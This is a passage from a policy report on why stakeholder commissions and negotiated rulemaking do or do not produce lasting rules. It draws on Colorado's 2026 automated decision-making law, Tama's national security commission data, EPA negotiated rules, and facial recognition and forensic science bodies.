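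The Senate passed the bill 34 to 1 on 7 May, and the House passed it 57 to 6 on 9 May. The Senate accepted the House's changes on 12 May. Polis signed it on 14 May 2026, according to the Colorado General Assembly's record, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision Making Technology* (2026) dates the signing to 20 May, but CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) reported a Thursday signing, which fits 14 May and not 20 May.

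The legislature made some changes that favoured consumers, cutting the cure period from 90 days to 60, setting it to expire in 2030, and clarifying that deployers must provide a human review, not just accept requests for one. The work group had no plan for getting its bill passed, and Robinson called the next steps "clear as mud". The framework survived mostly intact because the legislature's leaders adopted it. The majority leaders of both chambers sponsored the bill, whereas a facial recognition bill backed by a commission in Massachusetts repeatedly stalled in committee. Rodriguez, who had abandoned his own bill a year earlier, got the two things he had told Polis's office he wanted, which were that people would learn about a decision and have a chance to correct errors.

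### Open and closed talks on the same dispute

The task force and the work group each spent about five months on the same law, and Furman and Robinson sat on both. The task force met in public and could not agree on any major point, while the work group met in private and agreed on a whole bill. This supports Mansbridge and Martin's case for bargaining in private.

The work group and the task force differed in more than privacy. The work group was smaller and had a facilitator, and its members spent their time on drafts instead of presentations. They also started with a list of the points in dispute and knew from the special session that disagreement over liability could defeat a bill. The 2024 law was a year from taking effect when the task force reported, but 15 weeks away when the work group voted, and by then the federal government had threatened to challenge it.

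The special session met less than six months before the law was due to start, and legislators postponed the start date, so a close deadline was not enough by itself to produce an agreement. Privacy and a smaller group of negotiators probably helped the two sides agree on a text, while the deadline and the federal threat probably had more influence on how much the consumer side conceded. The effects of these factors cannot be separated in Colorado's case because they all changed at once.

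The work group's private talks are also harder to study than the task force's meetings, because the statute required the task force to publish summaries. Most of what is known about the bargaining comes from what work group members told reporters, so outsiders cannot tell when or why the consumer side dropped the duty of care, or what it got in exchange.

### Federal criticism and the attorney general's rules

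Federal objections continued after SB 26-189. On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy statement on AI accuracy, which Arnold & Porter summarise. The FTC acknowledged the changes to the law but wrote that "the new version poses many of the same concerns", and that federal consumer protection law might override it. It objected that the liability clause pressures developers to alter what their models produce. This argument is weaker than it was against the 2024 law, because the new law creates no duty to prevent discrimination beyond those in existing law. McDermott nevertheless expect xAI and the Justice Department to challenge the new law as well.

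The law also left part of the dispute to Weiser, who must adopt rules by 1 January 2027, the day the law takes effect. He collected informal comments until 13 July and filed draft rules on 11 August, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The rules also cover a separate law on chatbots. His department published a revised draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October.

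One contested rule concerns when software "materially influences" a decision, the test that replaced "substantial factor". Under the October draft, the state would presume such influence if the software's output was about the person, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the decision matched it. A company could rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that its staff independently reviewed substantial information. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, since a careful reviewer will often reach the same answer as accurate software. That is true, but it makes sense to require the evidence from the company, since only the company knows how its staff reached a decision.

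Privacy and consumer groups criticized the draft as too lenient on deployers. EPIC and two allied groups called it a positive step, but an EPIC lawyer testified that many of the rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility". Technology and banking groups asked for more time to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*, and the US Chamber wanted the rules to apply no earlier than twelve months after final publication.

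Weiser kept the January date and promised to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw replied that the promise does not bind future enforcement. Businesses have reason to worry, because Weiser cannot serve another term and Polis leaves office on 12 January 2027. Within weeks of the law's start, a new attorney general will decide how strictly to apply it.

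## What studies of many commissions and negotiated rules found

Studies of many bodies can sometimes separate the effects of different features, which a single case like Colorado's cannot do, because some bodies share one feature and differ in another. The largest studies cover panels of senior public figures who advise on US national security and committees that negotiate a single federal regulation, both of which resemble commissions of opposing stakeholders.

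### Fifty-five national security commissions

Jordan Tama, a political scientist at American University, has collected unusually detailed figures on how often a government takes a commission's advice. *U.S. National Security Commissions, 1981-2009* (Tama 2013) covers panels that worked between the start of Ronald Reagan's presidency and the end of George W. Bush's. It includes only temporary, purely advisory panels with at least one private citizen as a member, which excludes the commissions on military base closures.

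For each panel, Tama took the recommendations that got the most attention in its report and checked what the government had done about them two years later. Tama and Kirchhoff (2019), in *What Makes Commissions Successful*, a memo to the US commission on national security and AI, give the results for all 55 panels:

| Type of commission | Fully adopted | Partly adopted | Not adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
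| Set up after a disaster or scandal | 56% | 15% | 29% |
| Set up without one | 31% | 17% | 52% |

According to the memo, the AI commission should expect some government action on about half its recommendations. The National Commission on Forensic Science was not created in response to a sudden scandal. Six of its 20 recommendations led to instructions to federal staff, a result that at best roughly matches the second row.

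Tama explains the gap by arguing that a disaster makes the existing policy unpopular before officials have agreed on a replacement, and a commission's report then gives them one to unite behind. But a government under that much pressure would probably have changed something anyway, so the gap of 25 percentage points reflects the effects of both the crisis and the commission.

Case studies help with this problem. Tama, in *Terrorism and National Security Reform*, describes the Robb-Silberman Commission, which President Bush created in 2004 after inspectors failed to find the weapons that US intelligence had reported in Iraq. The commission proposed merging three FBI divisions into one national security service. The FBI's director objected, but Bush overruled him. Officials told Tama that the White House had not considered changes on that scale before the report. Their accounts are good evidence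 that this commission mattered, although they were recalling events from two to four years earlier.

Tama also asked 209 commission members, staff and officials to rate panels' effect on policy from 1 to 5. The 9/11 Commission scored highest, at 4.61, and a 1992 commission on women in the armed forces scored lowest, at 1.33. The median was 2.95. These ratings are less reliable than the adoption figures. In a discussion of the book in *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16* (Holsti, Dahl and colleagues, 2012), Loch Johnson pointed out that each panel was rated by between two and 20 people, with a median of six. A terrorism commission scored 3.08 although none of its main recommendations were adopted in the following year and a half, while the 1996 Aspin-Brown Commission on intelligence, on which Johnson had worked, scored 2.78 despite prompting several quiet reforms. Tama replied that officials would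 have taken behind-the-scenes influence into account. That may be true, but six answers are too few to rank panels whose scores are that close.

### Who creates the commission, and how much it has to cover

Tama found that panels created by the executive branch had more effect than those created by Congress, and that narrow mandates worked better than broad ones. Presidents and agency heads name members faster than Congress does, so their panels are more likely to report while people still care about the crisis that prompted them. These panels also tend to be less divided by party. A narrow mandate makes it easier for members to agree, and easier to campaign for the result.

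The original analysis covered 51 panels, so these are tendencies, and they have prominent exceptions. The 9/11 Commission had the highest score of all, even though Congress created it and gave it a very broad mandate. Its members agreed on a unanimous report and kept lobbying for it after the commission closed. By contrast, Harold Brown, who led the Aspin-Brown Commission, admitted to Tama that his panel "didn't make a big push".

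More than two-thirds of the panels Tama studied issued unanimous reports, according to his *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels* (The Wilson Quarterly, 2011). Most of their members, however, were not the kind of people who would sit on a commission of opposing stakeholders. James Baker, who co-chaired a panel on the Iraq war, thought it helped to appoint "has-beens" because they had no political axe to grind. A sitting legislator or a police chief speaking for an association of police chiefs has to answer to members or donors for a compromise, while a retired senator does not. President Obama's 2010 commission on the national debt had 12 sitting legislators among its 18 members, and only 11 of the 18 backed its plan.

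The debt commission also dealt with taxes and benefits, where a change costs identifiable people money. Tama expects his argument to hold outside national security, but he cannot test that with his statistics. The rates in the table are therefore probably too high for a commission whose members represent the interests it would regulate.

### Crises that divide people

A crisis seems to help only when both sides see it the same way. Glenn Hastedt, another reviewer in Holsti and colleagues, made this point about the Iraq war, which divided Americans, whereas a terrorist attack would have united them. Neither Bush nor Congress adopted the main proposals of Baker's panel, although Obama later based his Iraq plan on them.

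After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Tama thought the crisis made a commission more likely to make a difference, as he wrote in Good Authority's *Members of Congress want a commission to investigate the Capitol invasion*. But the parties disagreed about whether President Trump was responsible, and Just Security reported that the dispute had stalled the commission before it started. Senate Republicans blocked the bill to create it that May.

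The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created to study defence against cyberattacks, is an exception in the other direction. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, notes that no particular crisis prompted it. Yet Congress and the executive branch adopted 80% of its 82 initial recommendations in five years, according to a blog post quoted in Nextgov's *Cyberspace Solarium Commission turns five years old* (2025). That figure is not comparable with Tama's 31%, which covers only two years, but a single defence bill enacted 25 of the recommendations within a year of the report. The co-chairs, Senator Angus King and Representative Mike Gallagher, were sitting legislators who could promote the proposals in Congress. The legislators on the debt commission could do the same, but their parties disagreed far more about taxes and spending than about computer security.

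### Earlier counts and other countries

In a 1975 book, Thomas Wolanin made the first systematic count, tracing the government's response to 99 commissions. The executive branch or Congress acted on an important recommendation from roughly half of them. This test is easier to pass than Tama's, because a commission needs only one such recommendation to count as successful.

Evidence from outside the US is thinner, and little of it measures adoption. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, examined the 68 public inquiries that UK governments set up between 1990 and 2017. It found that a parliamentary committee had later checked in full what the government did about the findings of only six. Ministers may have acted on the other 62, but without such checks a minister can more easily accept a recommendation in public and then do nothing.

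### How negotiated rulemaking works

The Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990 sets out the steps, which Coglianese (1997), in *Assessing Consensus*, describes:

1. The head of an agency decides that negotiation suits the rule. The law's criteria include a limited number of affected interests and a reasonable chance of consensus within a fixed time.
2. The agency announces its plan, with a proposed list of members. Anyone left out has 30 days to object or apply for a seat.
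3. The agency forms a committee, normally of no more than 25 people. At least one member must have authority to speak for the agency, and a neutral mediator may run the meetings if the committee approves.
4. If the committee reaches consensus, it sends its text to the agency, which is expected to propose that text as the rule.
5. The public comments on the proposal as on any other, and the agency issues a final rule.

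Members sometimes also promise not to sue. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) negotiated its rule on wood stoves in 1986, the other parties agreed not to challenge the final rule if it matched the negotiated text.

Congress hoped that negotiating rules would save time and prevent lawsuits. Supporters of the bill told Congress that opponents challenged about 80% of the EPA's rules in court. But agencies rarely used the procedure. By the end of 1996, they had announced 67 negotiations, abandoned 13 and completed 35 rules. They had issued more than 47,000 final rules in total since 1983.

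### Coglianese and Harter on time and lawsuits

Cary Coglianese, then at Harvard, tested the two promises against the record. The evidence that negotiation saved time came from a 1992 study by Cornelius Kerwin and Scott Furlong. They found that substantial EPA rules took an average of 1,108 days, while four negotiated ones took 778, a saving of about eleven months. Coglianese measured all 12 of the EPA's completed negotiated rules:

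| Group of EPA rules | Average days | Median days |
|---|---|---|
| 150 substantial rules (Kerwin and Furlong) | 1,108 | 872 |
| Four negotiated rules (Kerwin and Furlong) | 778 | 868 |
| All 12 completed negotiated rules (Coglianese) | 1,013 | 777 |
| The same 12, plus three unfinished ones counted as if they had ended in December 1996 (Coglianese) | 1,129 | 1,104 |

Most of the time saved disappears in the third row, and all of it in the fourth. Coglianese's method also favored negotiation, because it counted from the agency's public announcement that it would negotiate, while Kerwin and Furlong counted from when a rule entered the EPA's internal tracking system. For the same four rules, Coglianese's method gives a duration about four months shorter. If the difference was similar for the other eight, the 12 would average about 1,140 days by Kerwin and Furlong's method, slightly longer than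 ordinary rules. Negotiation also took more working hours, since members had to attend long meetings in addition to the usual drafting and public comment.

Philip Harter, a lawyer whose 1982 report had persuaded US officials to try the procedure, called these findings "meaningless" and "fundamentally flawed". Some agencies had published a proposed rule before turning to negotiation, and Harter objected that counting from those notices made negotiation look very slow. Coglianese correctly answered that he counted only from when an agency announced that it would negotiate, so this objection fails.

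Harter had a better argument about particular cases. A rule on leaks of organic chemicals from industrial equipment took 1,823 days, partly because Congress rewrote the Clean Air Act after the negotiations and the EPA merged the rule into a larger one. Coglianese accepted the facts but replied that new legislation delays ordinary rules too.

With only 12 rules, cases like this make a large difference to the average. The longest negotiation, over protecting farmworkers from pesticides, took 2,528 days, and one party dropped out. Without that rule, the average falls to 876 days. Without the equipment rule as well, it falls to 781, almost exactly Kerwin and Furlong's figure. But it would be unfair to exclude the slowest negotiations and keep the slowest ordinary rules, since the average for ordinary rules is also well above their median. The figures do not show that negotiation is slower, but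 they do show that nobody had good grounds for promising it would be faster, especially as agencies are supposed to negotiate only rules on which agreement looks likely.

Coglianese found that opponents had challenged six of the 12 negotiated rules in court, a higher rate than for EPA rules overall. The overall rate must therefore have been below 50%, so the 80% that Congress had heard was wrong. A few years later, Harter claimed that negotiated rulemaking had succeeded remarkably and that Coglianese had overlooked differences between lawsuits. The complaint is reasonable in principle, since a trade association's suit over one technical clause counts the same as an industry's attempt to overturn the whole rule. But many suits against ordinary rules are narrow too, so to defend the original promise Harter needed to show that those suits were more serious than the ones against negotiated rules.

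Coglianese (2003), in *Empirical Analysis and Administrative Law*, again concluded that negotiated rules take as long as ordinary ones and end up in court more often. The Congressional Research Service's *Negotiated Rulemaking* also records doubts that negotiation saves time or reduces lawsuits. Coglianese has the stronger case in this dispute, although a difference of two or three lawsuits in a sample of 12 could easily be chance. The result still helps in judging commissions because it suggests that a signed agreement does not stop people from suing. Signatories may later disagree about what they signed, and people who took no part in the negotiations have not agreed to anything.

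### What the participants thought

Cornelius Kerwin and Laura Langbein instead studied whether participants valued the process. They first interviewed 101 participants in eight EPA negotiations, and 78% of those who answered said that the benefits of taking part had exceeded the costs. Representatives of environmental groups were noticeably less satisfied, and EPA officials were the most positive. Opponents had challenged at least four of the eight rules in court, so participants can value a negotiation even when it doesn't prevent a lawsuit.

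The sample was skewed in the procedure's favor, since seven of the eight negotiations had ended successfully. The researchers also dropped the farmworker negotiation because they had trouble finding its participants. For comparison, they interviewed about 50 people involved in six ordinary EPA rules. In an early draft of the results, 85% of the negotiators and 76% of the others said the benefits at least equalled the costs. The difference was not statistically significant.

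The full comparison was more favorable to negotiation than the early draft. According to Freeman and Langbein, negotiation was clearly better at producing information, helping participants learn and building trust, and participants found the resulting rules more acceptable. This is compatible with the early draft, because people can learn more from a process and still find that it takes more of their time. But Freeman and Langbein define legitimacy as acceptance by those who helped develop the rule, which excludes groups that refused to join or were never invited. Their measure would not capture the ACLU of Maryland's opposition to the state's facial recognition law, for example.

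Langbein (2002), in *Responsive bureaus, equity, and regulatory negotiation*, compared the fairness of the same two procedures. Negotiation appeared to make the agency more responsive to participants, but results were unequal under both procedures, and possibly more so under negotiation. Groups with more money can send better-prepared people to more meetings than, for example, a small charity with one lawyer.

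### Local forums and collaborative governance

Researchers use the term "collaborative governance" for forums in which a public agency and outside groups try to decide something by consensus. Ansell and Gash, in *Collaborative Governance in Theory and Practice*, reviewed 137 cases from many areas of policy and looked for conditions that recurred. Five of these concern the starting point and setting:

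- whether the groups have a history of conflict or cooperation;
- what incentives they have to take part;
- how unequal they are in power and resources;
- who leads the process;
- the forum's rules, including who can join.

Success also depended on participants talking face to face, building trust, and becoming committed to the process. Ansell and Gash found that early "small wins" helped, since a modest agreement gives each side a reason to believe the other will keep its word. Groups have less incentive to negotiate when they can get what they want elsewhere, for example from a court or a friendly legislature. The companies in the federal talks on facial recognition had little incentive to negotiate because doing nothing already suited them.

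The review is more useful for identifying what can go wrong than for estimating how often it does. Its model is based on other researchers' case studies, which did not share a single definition of success. American disputes over natural resources are also overrepresented. Neighbours who share a river have to deal with each other for decades, so they have more reason to cooperate than a software company and a national campaign group do.

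Later work has begun to test such models across cases. Ansell et al. (2020) examined how forums include the right people and found that actively managing inclusion mattered most. In practice, open invitations are not enough, so organisers have to notice who is missing, recruit them and keep them involved.

### When hostile coalitions settle

Paul Sabatier and Christopher Weible studied disputes that last ten years or more. Their approach, the advocacy coalition framework, treats each side as an alliance of campaigners, officials and researchers who share basic beliefs. Negotiation can end such a dispute, but persuasion seldom does, because members rarely give up those beliefs and tend to distrust evidence from the other side.

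Sabatier and Weible argued in 2007 that serious negotiation starts with a "hurting stalemate". As Hudson summarises it in *Hurting Stalemate*, both coalitions must find the present situation unacceptable, and neither can see anywhere else to pursue its aims. A policy broker, someone whose main interest is ending the conflict, can then help them reach terms. Sabatier and Weible also listed conditions for the talks, including a neutral leader, a consensus rule, broad representation and a year or more of regular meetings.

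The theory fits the invented negotiation over hiring software, where a deal became easier once uncertainty hurt both sides. It also explains why deadlock alone does not produce a settlement. The deadlock over facial recognition in Massachusetts, for example, does not hurt either side enough to make it settle.

The weakness of the idea is that a hurting stalemate is much easier to recognise afterwards. If the two sides settle, an observer can say that the stalemate must have hurt, and if they don't, that it didn't hurt enough. A fair test would measure, before the talks began, what each side expected to happen if they failed, but negotiators have good reasons to hide that. Koebele (2016) proposed adapting the framework to study collaborative forums systematically, which might at least make the predictions more specific.

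### What happens after adoption

All these measures cover only the early life of a recommendation or rule. Tama counted a recommendation as a success once the government adopted it, even if officials then carried it out badly. He argued that most commissions have disbanded by then and cannot influence what follows. That is a fair way to judge commissioners, but it gives a legislator little evidence of whether the resulting rule will last.

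Amy Zegart studied 12 reviews of US intelligence and counterterrorism between 1991 and the 9/11 attacks and found that agencies did not carry out the vast majority of the proposals. Tama attributes the contrast with his own results partly to her stricter standard, which counted a proposal as a success only if agencies carried it out, and partly to her choice of a decade without a major crisis in intelligence.

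The two standards can give very different results. Congress created the federal privacy board in the same year the 9/11 Commission proposed it, so the proposal passes Tama's test, but in 2012 Hastedt described the board as "virtually invisible". He suggested sorting recommendations by type, because he expected a new organisation to be much harder to carry through than a budget increase.

Studies of negotiated rules have a similar gap. Coglianese measures how long a rule takes only until the agency publishes the final version, which leaves out later changes. The EPA published its farmworker rule in August 1992, but Congress had to postpone parts of it in April 1994, and a year later the agency relaxed some of its requirements while farmworkers' advocates prepared to sue.

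The two-year window may also make executive panels look better than they are. They do well in Tama's figures because a president or agency head can create them quickly and act on their advice without waiting for Congress. But the same official, or the next one, can often undo the result just as quickly. A statute is harder to repeal, though it is more likely to take longer than two years to pass. Nobody has yet followed Tama's 55 commissions long enough to find out how many of the adopted recommendations survived.

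## Why some recommendations became lasting rules and others stalled

Tama stopped counting two years after each commission reported. This report has described only twelve bodies so far, but several have much longer records, and the one in Texas goes back two decades. The last column of the table shows the furthest step each body's work has reached on the five-test yardstick, and what stalled.

| Body | Members | Decision rule | Power | Forcing deadline | Addressee | Result |
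|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal forensic science commission, 2013–17 | 40, chosen by the Justice Department and NIST | Two-thirds | Advice | None | Attorney General | Durable: limits on expert wording, wider discovery. No reply to six of 20 recommendations |
| Texas forensic science commission, since 2005 | 9, chosen by the governor, partly from outside lists | Majority | Accredits laboratories, licenses analysts | None | Itself on licences; judges and agencies on advice | Durable: its statute and powers. Bite mark moratorium only recommended |
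| Massachusetts facial recognition commission, 2021–22 | 21, several chosen by their own organisations | None set; vote was 15–4 | Advice | None | Legislature | Recommended. Bills stalled in three sessions |
| Maryland working group, from 2021 | 14, invited by a senator | No vote | None | None | Legislature | In force since October 2024 |
| Federal privacy board, independent since 2007 | 5, chosen by the president, at most three from one party | Majority | Advice, with access to classified files | Expiry of surveillance powers in 2015 and 2026 | Congress, president, agencies | Durable: end of bulk telephone records. Judge's approval for searches for Americans not enacted |
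| Oakland privacy commission, since 2016 | 9, chosen by council members and the mayor | Majority | Advice, after compulsory reports | None | City council | Durable: the ordinance behind its reviews. Overridden on licence-plate cameras |
| San Diego privacy board, since 2022 | 9 volunteers | Majority | Advice | One year to review existing tools, later extended | City council | In force: the ordinance, since narrowed. Overridden on streetlight cameras |
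| New York City task force, 2018–19 | 17 and three chairs, chosen by the mayor | Consensus | Advice, no right to information | None | Mayor and council | Enacted: an algorithms officer. Most questions left open |
| US facial recognition talks, 2014–16 | Trade associations and privacy groups, until nine groups left | Agreement of those present | Voluntary text | None | Companies | Recommended. No company known to have adopted it |
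| UK copyright group, 2023–24 | Invited technology, creative and research bodies | Agreement | Voluntary code | Summer 2023, with no penalty | Developers and copyright holders | No text |
| Colorado task force, 2024–25 | 26, mostly chosen by the governor and legislative leaders | Consensus sought | Advice | Strict law due a year later | Legislature | Recommended: minor changes and more talks |
| Colorado work group, 2025–26 | About 18, chosen by the governor | Vote, in the end unanimous | Advice | Strict law due in 15 weeks | Governor and legislature | Enacted, to start on 1 January 2027 |

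### Six explanations

A deadline that hurts both sides best explains the 2015 law on telephone records, because supporters and opponents of surveillance both had something to lose if Section 215 expired. This explanation fits Maryland worst, because nothing there was due to expire. Police there may have expected some law to pass after the lopsided votes of 2023, and that may have worried them as much as a deadline would have. But if any kind of pressure counts as a deadline, no case could disprove the explanation. Legislators can also postpone deadlines, as Colorado did with its strict law when talks failed and San Diego did when it gave itself three more years to finish its reviews.

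Whether the government body receiving the recommendations wants them matters more than a commission's charter or voting rule. The best evidence is the federal forensic commission. Its charter and voting rule stayed the same when the Justice Department's leadership changed, but the department stopped replying to it. The UK copyright talks fit this explanation least well. Ministers wanted a code enough to convene a group to write one, but they never had a text to adopt. Government support therefore helps only once the opposing sides have agreed on something.

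It is hard to judge from outside whether legislative leaders are willing to spend time on a bill, and the sponsor's rank is evidently a poor guide. In Massachusetts the Senate's majority leader, Cynthia Stone Creem, filed a Senate version of the facial recognition bill. The Judiciary Committee approved it in September 2025 and sent it to the Senate Ways and Means Committee, where the Massachusetts Legislature listed no further action as of 24 November 2026. Both chambers have had a version since autumn 2025, and neither has voted on it. Colorado's bill, also sponsored by a Senate majority leader, passed in less than two weeks with few changes, according to KUNC's *Colorado’s fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* (2026).

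The Texas commission's legal powers and its own budget explain its influence over laboratories well. The federal commission had nothing similar, and Justice Department decisions to adopt its advice did not bind state or local laboratories. According to the National Commission on Forensic Science's *Reflecting Back* (2017), the department gave it some help by rewriting the terms of two grant programmes to support accreditation and encourage applicants to read the commission's recommendations. Laboratories that didn't want a grant could ignore these terms, whereas a Texas laboratory that loses its accreditation can hardly work for the courts. Maryland fits this explanation worst, since its working group had no statute, staff or money and still produced a law.

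Giving opposing groups control over their own seats does less to produce laws than one might expect. The best case for it is Texas, where the law has the chancellor of the University of Texas submit five names for one of the scientists' seats, in addition to the two lawyers' lists, according to the Texas Forensic Science Commission's website. The Texas Legislature kept the lawyers' lists in the 2013 bill that gave the governor all nine appointments. Those lists help explain why a prosecutor's vote on the commission influences other prosecutors, but not why a legislature passes a bill. Massachusetts fits the idea worst, because several of its organisations chose their own delegates and no law followed, while Colorado's governor picked every member of his work group and a law passed.

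As an explanation, access to information best fits the federal privacy board's report on telephone records, since Congress had an account from people who had read the classified files. Maryland's negotiators reached a deal even though, for most of their meetings, they wrongly assumed that the prisons department had the only facial recognition system in the state. The sponsor, Charles Sydnor, described this in testimony that appears in the same file as the police memo by Popkin, Mansfield and Mehu (2023). The privacy board also had full access on Section 702, but its 2023 majority did not get the requirement for a judge's approval that it recommended. Information seems to matter most for the quality of the text. New York's members, who had almost none, could write only general principles.

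New York is also the clearest example of the trouble with an open-ended question, since members spent much of a year on what counted as an automated decision system. The federal forensic commission had a similar problem on a larger scale. Patrick Gallagher, its first co-chair from NIST, compared the work to "building a plane in midair". The charter excluded digital evidence until 2015, and the final report lists subjects the members never settled, such as whether defendants should see the source code of forensic software. But a narrow question is not enough to get a law. The Massachusetts commission fits this explanation worst, since it had one technology and one main group of users to consider and finished 13 specific recommendations.

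### Getting a rule enacted

The two facial recognition cases help to separate these explanations because they were so similar. Democrats controlled both legislatures, and neither group faced a deadline that would force action. On paper Massachusetts had the stronger body, with a statute, reserved seats, a recorded vote and a published report. Yet the other state was the one that passed a law, so formal design did not decide the outcome here.

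The better explanation is that Maryland's sponsors won over police and prosecutors, who were comfortable without a law, by offering them text they could defend to their own members. Scott Shellenberger, the Baltimore County prosecutor, told legislators that a match could help to establish probable cause but could never be the sole basis for it. A prosecutor can emphasise the first half of that clause and a public defender the second. The Massachusetts report gave police chiefs no comparable text to defend.

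But supporters of the Maryland bill interpreted it differently. Shellenberger's testimony described searches limited to driver's licence records and mug shots. Popkin and colleagues' memo for the state's police chiefs and sheriffs described the bill as letting investigators use photographs from other states and open sources. Such ambiguity probably makes a deal easier to sign but harder to apply, since someone will eventually have to decide which interpretation is right.

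The police agreement was not final either. By the House hearing on 1 April 2024, the chiefs and sheriffs had moved from support to support with amendments, according to Maryland General Assembly records. The sponsors could accept changes that late because they had also run the talks. Once a commission disbands, nobody has the authority to accept changes on its behalf, and a legislator who rewrites its report risks losing the claim that the commission agreed to it.

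### Keeping it

Different factors matter once a rule exists, and the two forensic commissions are the better comparison for those. An attorney general closed the federal one by letting its charter lapse. Closing the Texas one would take a new statute, and legislators there have repeatedly voted to expand it. A statute can't fully explain why a commission lasts, because the federal privacy board has one too, and the president still stopped its work in 2025 by dismissing three members.

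Unlike the privacy board, the Texas commission must approve laboratories and most analysts before they can work. A report from the Texas Forensic Science Commission (2025) lists training on DNA mixtures, new voluntary licences, and working groups on firearms and rapid DNA testing. If a governor emptied the commission's seats, routine approvals for police laboratories would be delayed along with awkward inquiries. By contrast, when the privacy board stopped issuing reports, few people outside Washington noticed a missed deadline.

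A commission's survival, however, does not determine whether its proposals last. The federal commission closed in 2017, but most of what it recommended on expert discovery is now in the federal criminal rules. The Texas commission is busier than ever, but its bite mark moratorium still binds no judge. Whether a rule lasts depends mostly on the kind of document that contains it, since an attorney general can quickly withdraw a memo but cannot withdraw a federal court rule.

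An official who supports a commission's recommendation can adopt it fastest by memo, but a memo is also the easiest form to cancel. Sally Yates issued her discovery guidance fifteen days before the change of president, and it lasted partly because her successors chose to keep it. Members who want a more durable rule have to start the slower process while a supportive official is still in office, or find someone outside the commission to carry it on, as Judge Rakoff did with the criminal rules.

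### Whether agreement weakens the rule

Commissions may reach agreement only by weakening the rule or by going ahead without the firmest critics. In Colorado, the work group dropped some duties from the law. The law's sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, said that "everybody lost and everybody won" and that he would have liked more protection, KUNC reported. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and EPIC points out that people whose rights a company violates cannot sue the company under it. Representative Javier Mabrey, who voted for the law, wants to let them. Maryland's facial recognition law is weaker in other ways, but it lets anyone sue to make a police agency comply.

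Maryland is the better example of missing critics. The sponsors expanded the list of crimes for which police could use the technology to win support, but the ACLU, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and local members of Showing Up for Racial Justice stayed opposed. The ACLU's absence is easy to defend because it rejects any police use, so no bill allowing some use could have satisfied it. Leaving the Fund unsatisfied is harder to justify. It also preferred a ban, but it proposed specific changes to the bill that negotiators could use even without its support.

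Without such groups, a rule can solve only part of a problem. According to Shellenberger's summary, the bill bars police from disclosing a match before a witness identification, so officers can't tell a witness whom the software picked. But the ACLU's main worry about line-ups was that a false match looks like the real culprit, and withholding the match doesn't change the resemblance.

Supporters of these deals reply that a stricter rule protects nobody if it never takes effect. The facts so far strongly support this argument. Colorado's 2024 act never applied to any job application or loan. Massachusetts commissioners recommended in 2022 that prosecutors tell defendants about facial recognition matches, but prosecutors there still have no specific duty to do so. Maryland prosecutors have had one since October 2024.

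The reply assumes that the stricter rule would have failed anyway. Suppose a strict rule would prevent *S* wrongful decisions a year, a weaker rule would prevent *W*, and the strict rule has a probability *p* of ever applying. The weaker rule is then the better choice when *W* is greater than *p* × *S*. In an invented example where the strict rule would prevent 100 wrongful refusals a year and the weaker one 30, the compromise is worth taking only when *p* is below 30%. People who accept this arithmetic can still disagree about Colorado, because some think *p* was very low after the federal challenge and others think *W* is close to zero. Colorado's leaders also lowered *p* themselves by promising early on to soften the 2024 act.

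The formula leaves out what happens after a law passes. A weak law can make a stronger one easier to pass by giving regulators experience and showing that businesses can cope, but it can also use up legislators' interest. By the time Maryland's law took effect, Baltimore councilman Kristerfer Burnett had proposed further rules for the city, according to The Baltimore Banner. In Colorado, a spokesperson for a coalition of labour and consumer groups called the new law a "good first step", and Mabrey promised to force another debate. If neither state has strengthened its law after several more sessions, the case for accepting a weak one first will look worse.

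Some of the evidence needed to settle the argument may never exist. A court ruling on Colorado's 2024 act would have been the best guide to *p*, but the new law removed many of the provisions xAI challenged, and EPIC expects that some or all of the claims may now be moot. Evidence on *W* is easier to get. Colorado could publish how many people ask for a human review, how often reviewers reverse the decision, and whether reversal rates differ by race or disability. Crenshaw, arguing for businesses, complained that the attorney general's department had published no quantitative analysis of what its rules would cost. An estimate of how many decisions the rules would change would be just as useful.

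California will provide a rough comparison. Its regulations on automated decisions and Colorado's law both start on 1 January 2027, but a state privacy agency wrote California's regulations without needing its opponents to agree on a text. Researchers could compare how similar employers treat applicants in the two states, though Zweifel-Keegan notes that the thresholds for coverage differ widely, and California's rules leave out many organisations that Colorado's cover.

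Baltimore's counts of match reports for 2022 and 2023 give Maryland a baseline. If the law works, later reports should show searches concentrated on the listed crimes and fewer collapsed prosecutions. It is less certain that they can show wrongful accusations. The Legal Defense Fund objected that the bill's annual reports did not have to count false matches or complaints of bias. It cited a Politico analysis of New Orleans police records, which found that searches there rarely led to arrests and that police mostly ran them on Black people. A similar analysis of Maryland would require its agencies to keep and release equally detailed records.

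### How much twelve cases can prove

With twelve bodies and six explanations, almost any pattern could be due to chance. The cases aren't independent either, since the two Colorado groups debated the same law and shared members, and San Diego's ordinance resembles Oakland's. Several features also occur together, as they did in Colorado's work group, so their effects are hard to separate.

Choosing bodies that left good records adds a bias. An informal group that gives up after ten meetings usually leaves no record. Maryland's working group is known mainly because it succeeded and because people who supported the result described it, such as its sponsor and the Security Industry Association, which took part. If twenty similar groups failed unnoticed in other states, informal talks would look much less promising than they do in the table. Official accounts have a similar weakness. The National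 Commission on Forensic Science wrote in its final report that state and local laboratory directors had adopted some of its recommendations, but it didn't give a number.

The politics that precede a commission also affect what becomes of its recommendations. Leaders sometimes create one to delay action. New York's council removed the public list of systems from its bill and kept the task force, and Massachusetts got its commission when legislators gave up a near-ban. In both cases the people with power had just declined to adopt a strict rule, so unsurprisingly they were slow to adopt one later, however well the commission's members worked. At other times a deal is already close. Colorado's second group began with a list of disputed points from the first, and the governor was ready to back whatever it produced. A commission set up under such conditions will look effective even if it adds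 little.

The scoring also favours older bodies. Every durable result in the table comes from a body that was working by 2016, since a rule needs time to pass the fifth test. A body that issues many recommendations also has more chances for one to survive, which gives the federal forensic commission an advantage over a group that wrote a single bill.

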